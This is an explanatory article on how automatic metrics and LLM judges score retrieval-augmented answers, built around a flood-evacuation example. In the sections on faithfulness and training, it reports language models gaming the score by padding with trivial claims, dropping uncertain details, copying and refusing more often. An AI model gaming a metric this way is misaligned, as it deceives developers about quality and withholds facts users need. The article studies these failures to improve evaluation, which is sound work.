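Researchers have tested these scores on deliberately damaged text for several years. *Perturbation CheckLists for Evaluating NLG Evaluation Metrics* (Sai, Dixit and colleagues, 2021) describes 34 templates that each change a text in one respect, such as changing a cricketer's birth year from 1990 to 1950 or dropping a phrase. Fifteen annotators rated how much each kind of change altered the meaning. The team compared these ratings with the drop in 25 automatic scores, and the two disagreed for several kinds of change. *Towards Explainable Evaluation Metrics for Natural Language Generation* (2022) reports that BERTScore and two other metrics built on language models had trouble with antonyms and negations.

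*This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) describes a later experiment in which researchers damaged sentences step by step. The scores fell for other kinds of damage but stayed relatively high for negation. An answer that copied the Ashford reference and added only the word "not", as in "Residents of Zone B must not leave by 18:00 today", would get a ROUGE-1 F1 of 30/31, or 0.97, which is higher than the scores of all four original answers.

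In a test of this kind, published in August 2026, Mehta and colleagues took questions and reference answers from four public datasets and had a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, rewrite the answers. They then selected 500 variants by hand, covering eight kinds of change: negation, word forms, reordering, paraphrase, active and passive voice, direct and indirect speech, synonyms, and numbers. Some variants kept the original meaning and others changed it, and a good score should separate the two groups.

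They measured this with the area under the ROC curve (AUC). For every possible pass mark, the curve plots the share of meaning-preserving variants that would pass against the share of altered ones that would. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen preserved variant scores higher than a randomly chosen altered one, with ties counting as half. An AUC of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than guessing, and anything lower means the altered text tends to score higher. In the Ashford example, C is the only right answer and has the lowest ROUGE-1 score of the four, so the AUC is 0.

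| Score | Numbers | Negation |
|---|---|---|
| Token F1 (much like ROUGE-1) | 0.111 | – |
| Accuracy judged by embedding similarity | 0.111 | – |
| BERTScore precision | – | 0.381 |
| BERTScore recall | – | 0.297 |
| Accuracy judged by a language model | – | 0.695 |
| Faithfulness | 0.854 | 0.542 |

The dashes mark figures that Mehta and colleagues do not state in their text. They write that BERTScore, too, fails "catastrophically" on numbers, but the only figure they state for an embedding-based score on this task is 0.111, for embedding accuracy. Faithfulness, which compares the answer with the retrieved text rather than a reference, did far better. BERTScore had the best results overall and did well on changes of voice and indirect speech, scoring between 0.740 and 0.846. It seems good at recognising reworded facts but bad at detecting a changed fact when the wording is otherwise similar.

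The exact scores for numbers deserve less trust than their three decimal places suggest. The AUC of 0.111 is one ninth and token precision's 0.222 is two ninths, so both could come from just three preserved and three altered variants, which make nine pairs. Nine pairs can't produce the 0.854 for faithfulness, so if every score used the same variants, there were at least 17, eight of one kind and nine of the other. Mehta and colleagues don't report how many they used. Preserved variants were probably scarce, because changing a number nearly always changes the meaning, and with so few of them, one or two odd sentences could change the result a lot. The dilution argument is a separate reason to expect a poor result on numbers, so the direction of the result is believable despite the doubt about its size.

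### What radiologists found

Larger tests with expert readers come from radiology, where researchers compare AI-drafted reports on scans with reports by radiologists. As with a zone letter or a river height in a flood warning, the errors that matter can come down to a single word, such as "left" or "mild". The instructions for the automatic grader GREEN, reproduced in *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026), list six types of error, including a finding in the wrong anatomical location and a finding with the wrong severity. *ReEvalMed* (2025) explains that a wrong location can lead to the wrong diagnosis or procedure, and that a wrong severity can mislead doctors about how urgent a case is.

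*RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) gives the newest figures on how well automatic scores agree with radiologists' error counts. It measures agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings of the same reports and is 1 if the rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

| Test set | Reports compared with the reference | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | Radiologists with each other |
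|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReXVal (all errors) | Reports on other patients | 0.56 | 0.49 | 0.81 |
| MetricEval-BodyCT (all errors) | Rewritten copies of the reference, most with added errors | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.69 |
| RadEvalExpert (significant errors) | Reports by three AI systems | 0.04 | 0.03 | – |

The similarity scores work reasonably well on ReXVal, where a bad match may describe a different disease, but they barely work on MetricEval-BodyCT, where the texts closely resemble the reference and the errors are local. Corbière and colleagues' own metric, which uses a language model to match the two reports finding by finding, reached 0.53 on MetricEval-BodyCT, so software can detect at least some of these errors.

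The design of MetricEval-BodyCT may partly explain its near-zero result. A language model rewrote each reference in a reporting style that varied from one scan to the next, and the comparison pools all 300 reports. A report could therefore score badly for its style rather than its errors, which is also why answer C ranks last. Deliberate restyling can't explain the low agreement on RadEvalExpert, because those reports came directly from three AI systems. *RadEval* (2025), the original analysis of that test set, also found no statistically significant link between either score and the radiologists' total count of significant errors. Both results pool reports on different scans, so they don't show how well the scores would rank several reports on the same scan, which is closer to what a developer comparing systems needs.

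These results concern errors in general more than errors of location or severity. In MetricEval-BodyCT, 57% of the errors that radiologists logged were invented findings, while location and severity each made up only 2–6%. For that test set, Corbière and colleagues break agreement down by error type only for metrics that use a language model. None of those metrics scored above 0.22 on location or severity, while agreement between radiologists was 0.66 on location and 0.58 on severity. On RadEvalExpert, where their breakdown also covers BERTScore, no metric agreed significantly with the count of severity errors. These figures show that a developer couldn't use the overall score to find out whether a system gets locations right. They don't show that the metrics missed every location or severity error, because a single overall score can't be expected to follow one rare type of error closely.

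In *DisasterVLG*, Diba, Al-Mohannadi and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe photographs of disasters and answer questions about them. Scores for overlap with reference texts rose most, especially on reasoning tasks, while a score for factual agreement rose less. The two scales aren't directly comparable, so this is only suggestive, but one would expect it if the models had partly learned to write like the references. A developer who watched only the overlap scores would have overestimated the progress.

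### Recall, extra references and short answers

Similarity scores can register omissions through recall. Answer B has a ROUGE-1 precision of 0.78 but a recall of only 0.47, because it lacks eight of the reference's words. *On the Blind Spots of Model-Based Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of whether cutting off part of a text lowers its score. BERTScore's precision and F1 failed this test on news summaries, but the paper does not list BERTScore's recall among the failures. Recall is therefore worth checking separately from F1 for anyone who suspects that a system leaves things out.

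Recall can't show which words are missing, though. It is even lower for C than for B, although C leaves out nothing the reader needs. In Mehta and colleagues' test, just turning direct speech into indirect speech lowered the AUC of word-matching recall to 0.094. Recall also fails to catch answer A, which contains 14 of the 15 reference words, and it rewards a system for copying everything it retrieved. BERTScore recall is among the scores that He and colleagues list as failing when they submitted the source text itself in place of a summary. An answer that copied both Ashford passages, including Marlow's order, would get a ROUGE-1 recall of 13/15, or 0.87.

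Another reply is to write several reference answers and score each answer against the closest one. Suppose a second reference reads "Leave Zone B by 6 pm because a 3 m flood is forecast." Answer C's ROUGE-1 F1 then rises from 0.28 to 0.59, just above B's. More references would raise it further, so they do reduce the penalty for unusual wording. But adding a reference can never lower a score, so A stays at 0.93 and D at 0.80. The second reference also raises the scores of wrong answers with similar wording. If C gave the deadline as 8 pm, its score would still rise from 0.28 to 0.52. In summary tests by He and colleagues, which used ten references for each news article, ROUGE-L and BERTScore F1 still did not give the truncated summaries lower scores.

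Similarity mostly works for short answers. If the question is "By what time must Zone B leave?" and the reference is "18:00", the answer "20:00" scores 0 on word matching because it has no other words that could match. When Deng and colleagues cut their questions and answers down to little more than the numbers, most embedding models also became more accurate. Word matching would also give "6 pm" a score of 0, even though it is correct, but a program can convert times and units to one format before comparing them.

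The Ashford resident asked three things and needs an answer in sentences, so a developer would have to extract the zone, the time and the height from each answer before comparing them. Answer C gets all three right, A gets two, and B and D get none.

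## Faithfulness: support from the retrieved text

A developer who compares zones, times and heights one by one still needs a correct answer to every test question. Faithfulness doesn't require one, because it checks the claims in the LLM's answer against the retrieved text. It also penalises answer A much more than ROUGE does, because the wrong hour counts as one claim in three rather than one word in fifteen. But it can't penalise an answer for leaving the hour out.

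### From news summaries to RAG

The idea of faithfulness took shape in research on automatic summaries. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) had people check five one-sentence summaries of each of 500 BBC articles, four written by software and one by a journalist. The annotators marked every phrase that the article did not support, and found such phrases in more than 70% of the summaries. One summary called Sadiq Khan a "former London mayor", although the article mentioned him only as a likely candidate. ROUGE and BERTScore tracked these judgements less closely than a measure of entailment, which is whether the summary must be true if the article is.

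In FActScore, Min and colleagues checked single claims against Wikipedia, instead of whole summaries against their source articles. They called the share of supported claims "factual precision". Human checkers scored biographies at 42.5% for InstructGPT, 58.3% for ChatGPT and 71.5% for PerplexityAI. Later in 2023, Es and colleagues calculated the same share for RAG answers, checking claims against the retrieved text.

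### Scoring the Ashford answers

In the Ragas procedure, a language model first receives the question and the answer, and breaks each sentence of the answer into one or more statements. A second prompt gives it the retrieved text and those statements, and asks for a brief explanation and then a yes or no for each. The score is:

> faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

The two passages about Ashford and Marlow give these results:

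| Answer | Claims | Supported | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Zone B must leave; the deadline is 20:00 today; the water will reach 3 metres | Zone and height | 2/3 |
| B | Residents must leave; the water will reach dangerous levels | Both | 2/2 |
| C | Zone B must leave; the deadline is 18:00; the water will reach 3 metres | All | 3/3 |
| D | Zone D must leave; the deadline is 21:00 today; the water will reach 2 metres | All, if the checker ignores which town passage 2 describes | 3/3 |

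When we switch from ROUGE to faithfulness scoring, A drops from first to last, and C rises from last to a tie for first with B and D. This raises the AUC for this example from 0 to 0.67. A more careful checker could break the tie with D by detecting that passage 2 is about Marlow, but no improvement of that kind would break the tie with B.

Es and colleagues tested their score on questions about 50 Wikipedia pages. ChatGPT answered each question with and without the page's introduction, and human annotators chose the more faithful answer. The score matched their choice 95% of the time, compared with 72% when ChatGPT simply rated each answer's faithfulness from 0 to 10, so splitting the answer into claims seems to help a lot. But this was a fairly easy test, since an answer written from memory is likely to differ from the page in several places, while answer A differs from passage 1 in only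 one.

Tools also differ in how they score claims that the text neither supports nor contradicts. Bal and Puhan (2026), in *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, used DeepEval, a popular evaluation toolkit, to score answers to 250 medical questions. Five RAG systems scored between 0.893 and 0.902 for faithfulness. The same language model scored 0.978 without retrieved text, which Bal and Puhan attribute to the tool having no text for those answers to contradict. A checker that looks only for contradictions would still catch the 20:00 in answer A, but it would accept an invented emergency shelter that neither passage mentions.

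### Support and truth

A claim can be true without being faithful. One summary in the BBC study dated the London mayoral election to 2016, which was correct but not in the article. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Natural Language Processing* (2024) points out that an answer can also be faithful to retrieved text that is itself incorrect. If the Ashford order had mistakenly given the time as 18:00 instead of 16:00, answer C would still score 3/3, and the woman in Zone B would leave two hours late.

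Support is still worth measuring, partly because anyone can check it before the truth is known. At noon, a reader can check whether the forecast says the river will reach 3 metres, even though nobody yet knows whether it will. Min and colleagues argue more generally that a claim's truth should depend on a source that users consider reliable, because sources often conflict.

The result depends heavily on which source the claims are checked against. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) had people check 786 claims from biographies by searching the whole internet. FActScore, which consults one Wikipedia page per person, agreed with the human judgments on 70% of the claims. The team's own checker, which also runs a web search on any claim that Wikipedia does not support, agreed on 89%. In one case, FActScore rejected a true claim about who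 directed *The Devil's Advocate* because the information was on the film's page, not the actor's.

### Why a vaguer answer never loses

If the retrieved text T entails a claim c, and c entails a vaguer claim c′, then T also entails c′. For example, passage 1 entails that residents of Zone B must leave by 18:00, which entails that some residents must leave today, so passage 1 supports both claims.

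If an answer makes n claims and the text supports s of them, its faithfulness is s/n. This has two consequences:

- Replacing a claim with a vaguer one leaves n unchanged and can't reduce s. It can increase s if the text did not support the original claim. If answer A gave the deadline as "today" and not 20:00, its score would rise from 2/3 to 3/3.
- Deleting a claim from a fully supported answer changes the score from n/n to (n − 1)/(n − 1), which is still 1 as long as at least one claim remains.

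When the text supports only some of an answer's claims, deleting a supported claim lowers the score and deleting an unsupported one raises it. A system can therefore raise its expected score by dropping the claim it estimates is least likely to be supported. Suppose it estimates a 0.99 chance that the text supports its claim about the zone, 0.95 for the height and 0.8 for the deadline. Its expected faithfulness is the average, 0.91. Without the deadline it would be 0.97, and with the zone alone 0.99. The score doesn't measure how badly the resident needs the deadline.

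Min and colleagues acknowledge that FActScore ignores omissions. Their example is a short biography of Mary I of England that has high precision and describes her exclusion from the succession, but omits how she returned to it and became queen. FActScore also gives every claim equal weight, so if the biography had included her route to the throne, it would have counted for no more than her mother's name.

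The proof assumes that if the checker accepts a claim, it also accepts everything that follows from that claim. A real LLM judge sometimes won't, but vague claims are usually easier to verify than precise ones, so its mistakes are unlikely to reverse the result. The proof also assumes that the splitter extracts as many claims from the vaguer wording as from the original. If it merged the two supported claims in answer A into one, the score would drop to 1/2. The number of claims doesn't affect the score of a fully supported answer.

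"Vaguer" also has to mean logically weaker, and cutting words does not always weaken a claim. Removing the zone from "Residents of Zone C need not leave" gives "Residents need not leave", which is stronger and, in Ashford, false. Answer B's score of 2/2 also assumes that the checker reads "Residents must leave" as "some residents must leave". If the checker reads it as "all residents must leave", passage 1 doesn't support it, and B gets 1/2. A system could avoid this risk by writing "some residents", but that would be no more useful to the woman in Zone B.

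Even the result for answer A depends on wording. A strictly logical checker could accept "Residents of Zone B must leave by 20:00", because anyone who must leave by 18:00 must also be gone by 20:00. The splitter in the table instead wrote "the deadline is 20:00", which passage 1 contradicts. An LLM judge would probably interpret either version as a person would, but a developer who cares about deadlines should test this.

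### Longer answers have lower precision

Zhao and colleagues found that GPT-4o's factual precision fell when it had to make more claims. They asked it for biographies of 183 people at five lengths, changing only the requested length in the prompt. Factual precision was 94.5% at 100 words, 92.2% at 200 and 90.5% at 500. For descriptions of 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus, it fell from 98.1% at 100 words to 96.9% at 500.

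They then tested three explanations:

- *Early errors lead to later ones.* They planted a mistake in the first sentence and let the model continue. Precision in the rest of the biography was 91.2%, against 90.8% without the planted mistake.
- *Long texts are harder to keep accurate.* They had the model write about a person's early life before a 200-word section on the person's career. When the first part grew from 100 to about 400 words, precision in the career section barely moved, from 92.5% to 92.3%.
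- *The model runs out of facts it is sure of.* They compared 400 words on one topic with 400 words divided between two. Dividing the space raised precision by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points.

The third explanation fits best. As in the calculation with three probabilities, the model states its surest facts first, and each further claim lowers the average. The study covers only one model writing from memory, and a RAG system may behave differently. But two short passages also contain a limited number of facts, and a model that has to fill a page from them will probably start guessing.

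If the number of claims grows in proportion to the number of words, a 500-word biography contains about 4.8 times as many supported facts as a 100-word one, and about 8.6 times as many errors. Which one a reader should prefer depends on how much the extra facts are worth to them and how much harm the errors do. Ranking by precision alone leaves out both considerations and always puts the shorter biography first.

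### Padding with trivial claims

A system can also raise its score by adding claims, if they are safe enough. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) demonstrate this in *CORE*. They wrote a few sample biographies made up of obvious statements, such as that a footballer is part of a football squad, and others that repeated one easy fact in different words. They generated more examples from these and trained two language models, Mistral-7B-Instruct and the much weaker GPT-2 from 2019, to write in each style. They propose a filter, also called CORE, as a remedy.

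| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with CORE |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% |
| Mistral, trivial | 83.0% | 36.2% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% |
| GPT-2, trivial | 82.2% | 0.7% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% |

GPT-2 easily outscored Mistral's ordinary biographies by writing almost nothing of substance. Repetition didn't help GPT-2, probably because a model has to get at least one fact about a person right before it can benefit from repeating it. The gains were smaller where ordinary answers already scored well. On medical questions, which the team scored with a different tool, trivial answers got 83.6% and ordinary ones 83.4%.

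In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues took normal biographies and rewrote each supported claim as a false one with 50% probability. They then added trivial or repetitive sentences. With enough of these, the altered biographies scored higher than the originals. Similarly, adding seven more supported claims to Answer A, such as "flooding is expected" and "Ashford is affected", would raise its score from 2/3 to 9/10 without correcting its wrong deadline of 20:00.

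CORE works between the splitter and the checker. The user lists claims that are true of almost anything in the subject area, such as "this person exists", or has a language model list them. Each claim in the answer then gets a weight:

> weight = −log P(claim | the obvious claims)

If the obvious claims make another claim certain, that claim has a probability of 1 and a weight of 0. Among the sets of claims in which no claim entails another, the program picks the one with the greatest total weight and sends only those claims to the checker.

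### Training a model on the score

Those models learned to pad from examples that people had written for the purpose, but models can also find such shortcuts by themselves when trained to score well. In *Copying Is Not Grounding*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise the share of its sentences that the retrieved text supports. The model wrote eight answers to each question, and the training made those with above-average scores more likely. In the results below, "empty" sentences are those that a checker accepts given only the question, and the last column measures whether the answers contain the expected facts.

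| Training | Faithfulness | Words per answer | Empty sentences | Refusals | Expected facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 74 | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness only | 98.9% | 14 | 18.1% | 0.0% | 27.6% |
| With a penalty for drifting from the original model | 92.3% | 60 | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a penalty for copying | 92.0% | 37 | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

Training on faithfulness alone made the model copy more from the passages and write far shorter answers. Copying isn't necessarily bad for the reader, and passage 1 word for word would serve the woman in Zone B well, but the shorter answers contained far fewer of the expected facts (last column). The penalties reduced copying, or at least stopped it from growing, but the model then wrote less informative sentences and refused more questions. All three trained versions were more faithful than the original, so a developer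 who looked only at the first column would have adopted any of them, even though they all gave fewer of the expected facts.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports a similar result for answers from memory. Training on factual precision alone raised precision by 24.7 percentage points, but the new answers won only 43.5% of comparisons with the original model's. In another version the win rate was 36.9%, and general, correct statements with little bearing on the question had inflated the score. Adding a reward for relevance raised the win rate to 54.4% and kept nearly all of the gain in precision.

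In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) retrained models with five published methods for improving factual accuracy. When they removed claims unrelated to the prompt, precision fell by 4 to 15 points for every method that wrote long answers. For one method, 36% of the biographies contained such claims. Another method's published model took deleting claims to the extreme by refusing most of the questions in a test of short factual answers, and its score rose because the metric excluded refusals.

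### Replies to the objection

Faithfulness metrics were designed to catch invented content, and they are good at it. In the study of BBC summaries, over 90% of the phrases that added information absent from the article were also wrong. Summarisers have improved a great deal since 2020, but an unsupported evacuation deadline is still a serious warning sign, so there is good reason to act on a low score. The objection to faithfulness metrics concerns high scores. B's perfect score is no evidence that B tells residents what they need to know.

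Faithfulness also catches altered numbers. It gave answer A the lowest score of the four, and it was far better than the similarity scores at spotting changed numbers in Mehta and colleagues' test. Padding can hide the error in an average, but a developer can fail any answer that contains even one unsupported claim, so that answer A fails however long it is. However, this rule increases the incentive to leave details out. With the probabilities used earlier, and assuming the three claims are independent, an answer with all three details passes 75% of the time, and one without the deadline passes 94% of the time.

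FActScore has a length penalty, which looks like a direct answer to omission. In the software that Min (2023) released, an answer with n claims keeps its full score if n is above 10. Otherwise the program multiplies the score by:

> exp(1 − 10/n)

The default of 10 claims suits biographies, where it amounts to about two sentences, and users can change it. Setting it to 3 for the Ashford question would leave C's score at 1 and reduce B's to exp(1 − 3/2), or 0.61, so the right answer would beat the vague one. But B could recover full marks by adding "Flooding is expected in Ashford". The penalty depends only on the number of claims, so a vague answer can avoid it by adding trivial ones.

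Min and colleagues also recommend reporting the number of claims alongside the score. This is useful because two models can have similar precision but write very different amounts. Alpaca 7B scored 39.7% with 17 claims per biography, and Vicuna 7B scored 38.9% with 46. Like the penalty, the count does not show whether those 46 claims include the fact a reader needed.

Filters for trivial claims go further by stopping empty answers from getting full marks, but incomplete answers still can. Pham and colleagues' own training method gives no credit to copied sentences or to those that a checker would accept from the question alone. Across 20 combinations of model and dataset, the median result was a 38% lower error rate in the sentences that the models wrote themselves, and 46% more supported sentences of this kind. On the Ashford question, such a filter would discard "Residents must leave",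 because the question already implies that someone must. It would keep "Some residents must leave by this evening", which adds to the question and is supported by passage 1 but gives no zone or hour. Similarly, CORE would remove "flooding is dangerous" if the developer listed that as obvious, but it would still give 1/1 to an answer consisting only of "Residents of Zone B must leave".

Pairing faithfulness with a measure of recall does answer the objection, because recall is measured against a list of facts that the answer should contain. *Beyond Precision* (Jafari, Allan and Iyyer, 2026) does this and gives more weight to facts that are central to the question. If the zone, deadline and height were on the list, C would have all three and B none. Faithfulness is still necessary, because a system can also exploit a score based on recall alone. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) found this in models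 trained to satisfy lists of requirements, and reduced the problem by also requiring every part of an answer to be correct and necessary.

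## Relevance scores and overall ratings by an LLM judge

A faithfulness score doesn't depend on the question. The Ashford resident asked for a zone, an hour and a height, and answer B got full marks without giving any of them. Comparing the answer with the question seems like a natural way to catch such omissions.

### Working back from the answer to the question

Ragas calculates answer relevance in three steps. An LLM receives the answer and writes several questions that it would fit. A second model turns those questions and the user's real question into embeddings. The score is the average cosine similarity between the real question and the n generated ones:

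> answer relevance = (1/n) × Σᵢ cos(real question, generated question i)

An answer that wanders off the subject produces questions about something else, and the average drops. Es and colleagues wanted the score to penalise incomplete or padded answers, but not false ones. For the Ashford answers, a model might write questions like these:

| Answer | Question it would fit |
|---|---|
| A | Who must leave today, by when, and how high will the water get? |
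| B | Why must residents leave? |
| C | Which zone must people leave, by when, and how deep will the flood be? |
| D | Who must leave today, by when, and how high will the water get? |

Answers A and D produce the same question, which is very close to the real one, so both should score about as well as C. Changing one zone or hour to another doesn't change what an answer is about. The model might copy a value into its question ("Why must Zone D leave by 21:00?"), but the real question contains no zone or hour, so a wrong value lowers the score about as much as a right one. If D had begun "In Marlow", nobody in Ashford would have followed it, but the generated question would have been about Marlow, and D's score would probably have dropped. The score therefore favours the version of D that misleads people over the one they would ignore.

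Answer B should score somewhat lower, because its question covers neither the time nor the height. The drop may be small, since the subject is still a flood and an evacuation. It also depends on the resident's wording. If she had asked "What should people in Ashford do about the flood?", B would fit almost perfectly, and someone who doesn't know the town has evacuation zones might well ask that.

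Es and colleagues tested the relevance score on this kind of fault by having ChatGPT write a deliberately incomplete answer to each question. The score agreed with human annotators on which answer was more relevant 78% of the time, less often than the faithfulness score agreed with them on its own task. So the relevance score reflects some omissions, mainly of things the question explicitly asks for.

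### One overall rating

An LLM judge can also grade the whole answer. The prompt contains the question, the answer and an instruction such as "rate the helpfulness of this answer from 1 to 10". This method is cheap and flexible, and the judge can draw on what it learned in training about what good answers contain. It often works well for general quality. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (DeLucia, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2023 study in which GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time about which chatbot answer was better, although GPT-4 had biases, including one related to length.

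A judge that receives only the question and the answer cannot tell that 20:00 is wrong in answer A, or that answer D is about Marlow. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) ran three judges with and without the source material to measure the effect. On one set of claims, the best judge without the source had a balanced accuracy of 0.587, where 0.5 is chance. The worst judge with the source reached 0.775, even though the most expensive of the three cost at least ten times as much as the cheapest.

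A judge may also need the source to notice omissions. In one of their examples, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and a RAG system replied that its passages didn't answer the question. The judge found nothing wrong in three attempts without the passages, but when given them, it pointed out that the first passage gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

Answer B should be easier to assess because the resident asked for the details it lacks, but a judge still has to notice that they are missing.

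### Tests with missing content

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested a very simple form of this ability. They removed about 10% of the lines from poems, number sequences and proposed code changes, gave 14 models both the original and the shortened version, and asked which lines were missing. A short program could do this perfectly. They scored the models by F1, which falls when a model misses a gap or lists a line that is still there:

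| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% | 71.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% | 69.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% | 42.0% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9% | 21.9% | 17.3% | 14.7% |

The models found added lines much more easily than missing ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 4 Maverick all scored about 99.5% at finding lines from *Harry Potter* that the team had inserted into the poems, but only 73.5%, 30.2% and 32.8% respectively at finding missing lines.

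Fu and colleagues suggest that the cause is attention, the mechanism by which an LLM weighs different parts of its input. A model can attend to an added line but not to a gap. When they marked each gap with the words "missing line", the average scores of the same three models rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, from 35.5% to 52.1% and from 40.2% to 62.1%. This supports their explanation, but two of the models still did poorly, so the explanation must be incomplete.

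These models came out in the first half of 2025 or earlier, and newer models have since overtaken them, so the scores are a poor guide to how current models would do. The task also differs from judging a flood answer. A flood answer has far fewer lines to compare, which helps, but the judge usually has no complete version to compare them with.

In *All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions and then removed the most important piece of information from each answer. For example, an answer about Geronimo's tribe lost the sentence that named the Apache. On questions with a single answer, the average FActScore was 82.6% before the cut and 82.8% after it, as one would expect from a measure of faithfulness. The share of vital facts present, based on a list that GPT-4o drew up from source documents, fell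 from 52.4% to 27.5%.

In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested an LLM judge's overall ratings of clinical notes. They made 500 pairs of notes, each pair based on a consultation transcript, and used 495 in the main test. One note in each pair was complete, and the other had a single fault, which was a missing fact in 293 pairs and an added or altered fact in 202. A GPT model read the transcript with each note and rated the notes separately. Its score was the share of pairs in which it rated the faulty note lower, with ties counting as half, so guessing would score 0.5.

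Eight versions of the judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but only between 0.50 and 0.63 on missing ones. The best version reached only 0.68 when the missing fact was critical. In practice, a developer has one note and no perfect version to compare it with. The best of the versions that scored notes out of ten flagged 8.3% of notes with a missing fact and 6.5% of complete notes, which is hardly better than flagging notes at random.

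Fox and colleagues sell evaluation tools and recommend their own method, so they had some interest in finding that ordinary judges fail. They also ran these judges without letting them reason before answering. But the pattern recurred with a Gemini model, which scored at least 0.95 on added or altered facts and 0.55 to 0.68 on missing ones. People may not share this weakness. In a study of AI-drafted messages to patients that Fox and colleagues cite, doctors caught omissions about as often as other errors, although they caught only a quarter to a third of each.

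Reading a judge's explanation as well as its score helps a little. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists* (2024), judges' explanations sometimes mentioned a deliberately added flaw even though the altered answer received the same score as the original.

A judge's explanation may also name the wrong omission. DeLucia and colleagues asked three models, including GPT-5 Mini, whether answers to patients' questions left out anything important, and compared their verdicts with clinicians'. The AUC ranged from 0.49 to 0.66, excluding a checklist test whose scoring was circular. When judge and clinician both called an answer incomplete, they identified the same omission only 24.6% of the time, and entirely different ones 30.2% of the time. In one case about lifting weights while pregnant, the clinician identified a missing warning about weights that could fall on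 the abdomen, while the judge identified a missing list of conditions that make exercise unsafe. A developer who followed the judge's comments would have lengthened the answer without adding the warning.

GPT-5 Mini also matched the reasons, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But all these prompts directed the judge to look for missing content, and it would be surprising if a prompt to "rate helpfulness" did better.

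### The RESPONSE study

In *RESPONSE*, a study about disasters, Diallo, Bikakis and colleagues (2025) report a more encouraging result. They showed people photographs of incidents such as floods and wildfires. Each person named the main problem and a missing resource, and proposed what to do immediately, after a week and after a month, in no more than 15 words each. GPT-4 turned the problems into questions, and environmental engineers checked a sample of the proposals. The dataset contains 1,789 annotated instances and 6,037 sets of three questions.

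GPT-4 and Claude 3 then answered the questions under a similar word limit. Fifty evaluators compared GPT-4's answers with the human ones, using 100 questions for each time frame. They preferred GPT-4's answer this often:

| Time frame | As more sufficient | As more useful | As the one to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 31.4% | 37.3% | 37.3% |
| After a week | 56.0% | 56.0% | 58.0% |
| After a month | 62.0% | 64.0% | 57.9% |

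GPT-4 did worst on the most urgent questions, sometimes because its advice was too general. When asked how to protect a flat near a river from flooding, it wrote "avoid contact, report to authorities immediately", while the human answer recommended sandbags. Yet the BERTScores for GPT-4's answers barely differed between time frames, at 0.59, 0.59 and 0.60.

Diallo and colleagues also had GPT-4o grade answers from 1 to 5 on resource management (how well the answer uses what is available), temporal-location feasibility (whether the action suits the time and place) and individual impact (whether the advice is safe and practical). The human answers averaged 0.81 out of 1, Claude 3's 0.75 and GPT-4's 0.68. The overall judgement correlated at 0.82 with the evaluators' preferences, counting a win for GPT-4 as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as −1.

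This is good evidence that a judge given suitable dimensions can roughly reproduce ordinary people's opinions of short pieces of disaster advice. It doesn't show how well a general prompt such as "rate helpfulness" would work, because the team never ran GPT-4o without the dimensions. People rated only GPT-4's answers, so the correlation doesn't test whether the judge was right to put Claude 3 ahead. Diallo and colleagues also don't say whether they calculated the correlation over single answers or over averages, which usually correlate more strongly.

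The study also provides little evidence about missing details. Fifteen words leave hardly any room for a place, a time and an amount, and "use sand bags" contains none of them. The feasibility dimension covers whether an action suits the time and place, not whether the answer states them. Answer B might score well on feasibility because leaving is the right action in Zone B.

### Naming the details

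Fox and colleagues' test included a judge that scored several named dimensions, as GPT-4o did in RESPONSE, and others that checked more concrete items. The same GPT model did the judging in every row:

| What the judge had to do | Missing facts | Added or altered facts |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the transcript supports the note | 0.500 | 0.875 |
| Rate support and completeness together from 0 to 10 | 0.585 | 0.895 |
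| Score several named dimensions | 0.568 | 0.890 |
| Answer a checklist of about 25 items | 0.647 | 0.744 |
| Check about 62 facts one at a time | 0.817 | 0.665 |

Naming dimensions was no better than just asking about completeness. Checking individual facts was far better at finding omissions but worse at finding added or altered facts, so it has to be used with a faithfulness score.

Giving the judge a list of facts helps, but requiring a separate verdict on each fact helps more. On a smaller set of pairs, the result for missing facts rose from 0.570 to 0.634 when the judge had a list but still gave one overall score. It rose to 0.786 when the judge had to mark each fact on a similar list "present" or "absent".

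Language models wrote these lists from the transcripts, so nobody had to supply the facts by hand. Deciding which facts mattered was harder. The 62-fact method flagged 98.7% of complete notes, because no sensible note includes everything said in a consultation. When two leading models graded the importance of the same details without guidance, their agreement (Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect) was only 0.18. Two graders with a written rubric reached 0.66, although the models and details were not all the same.

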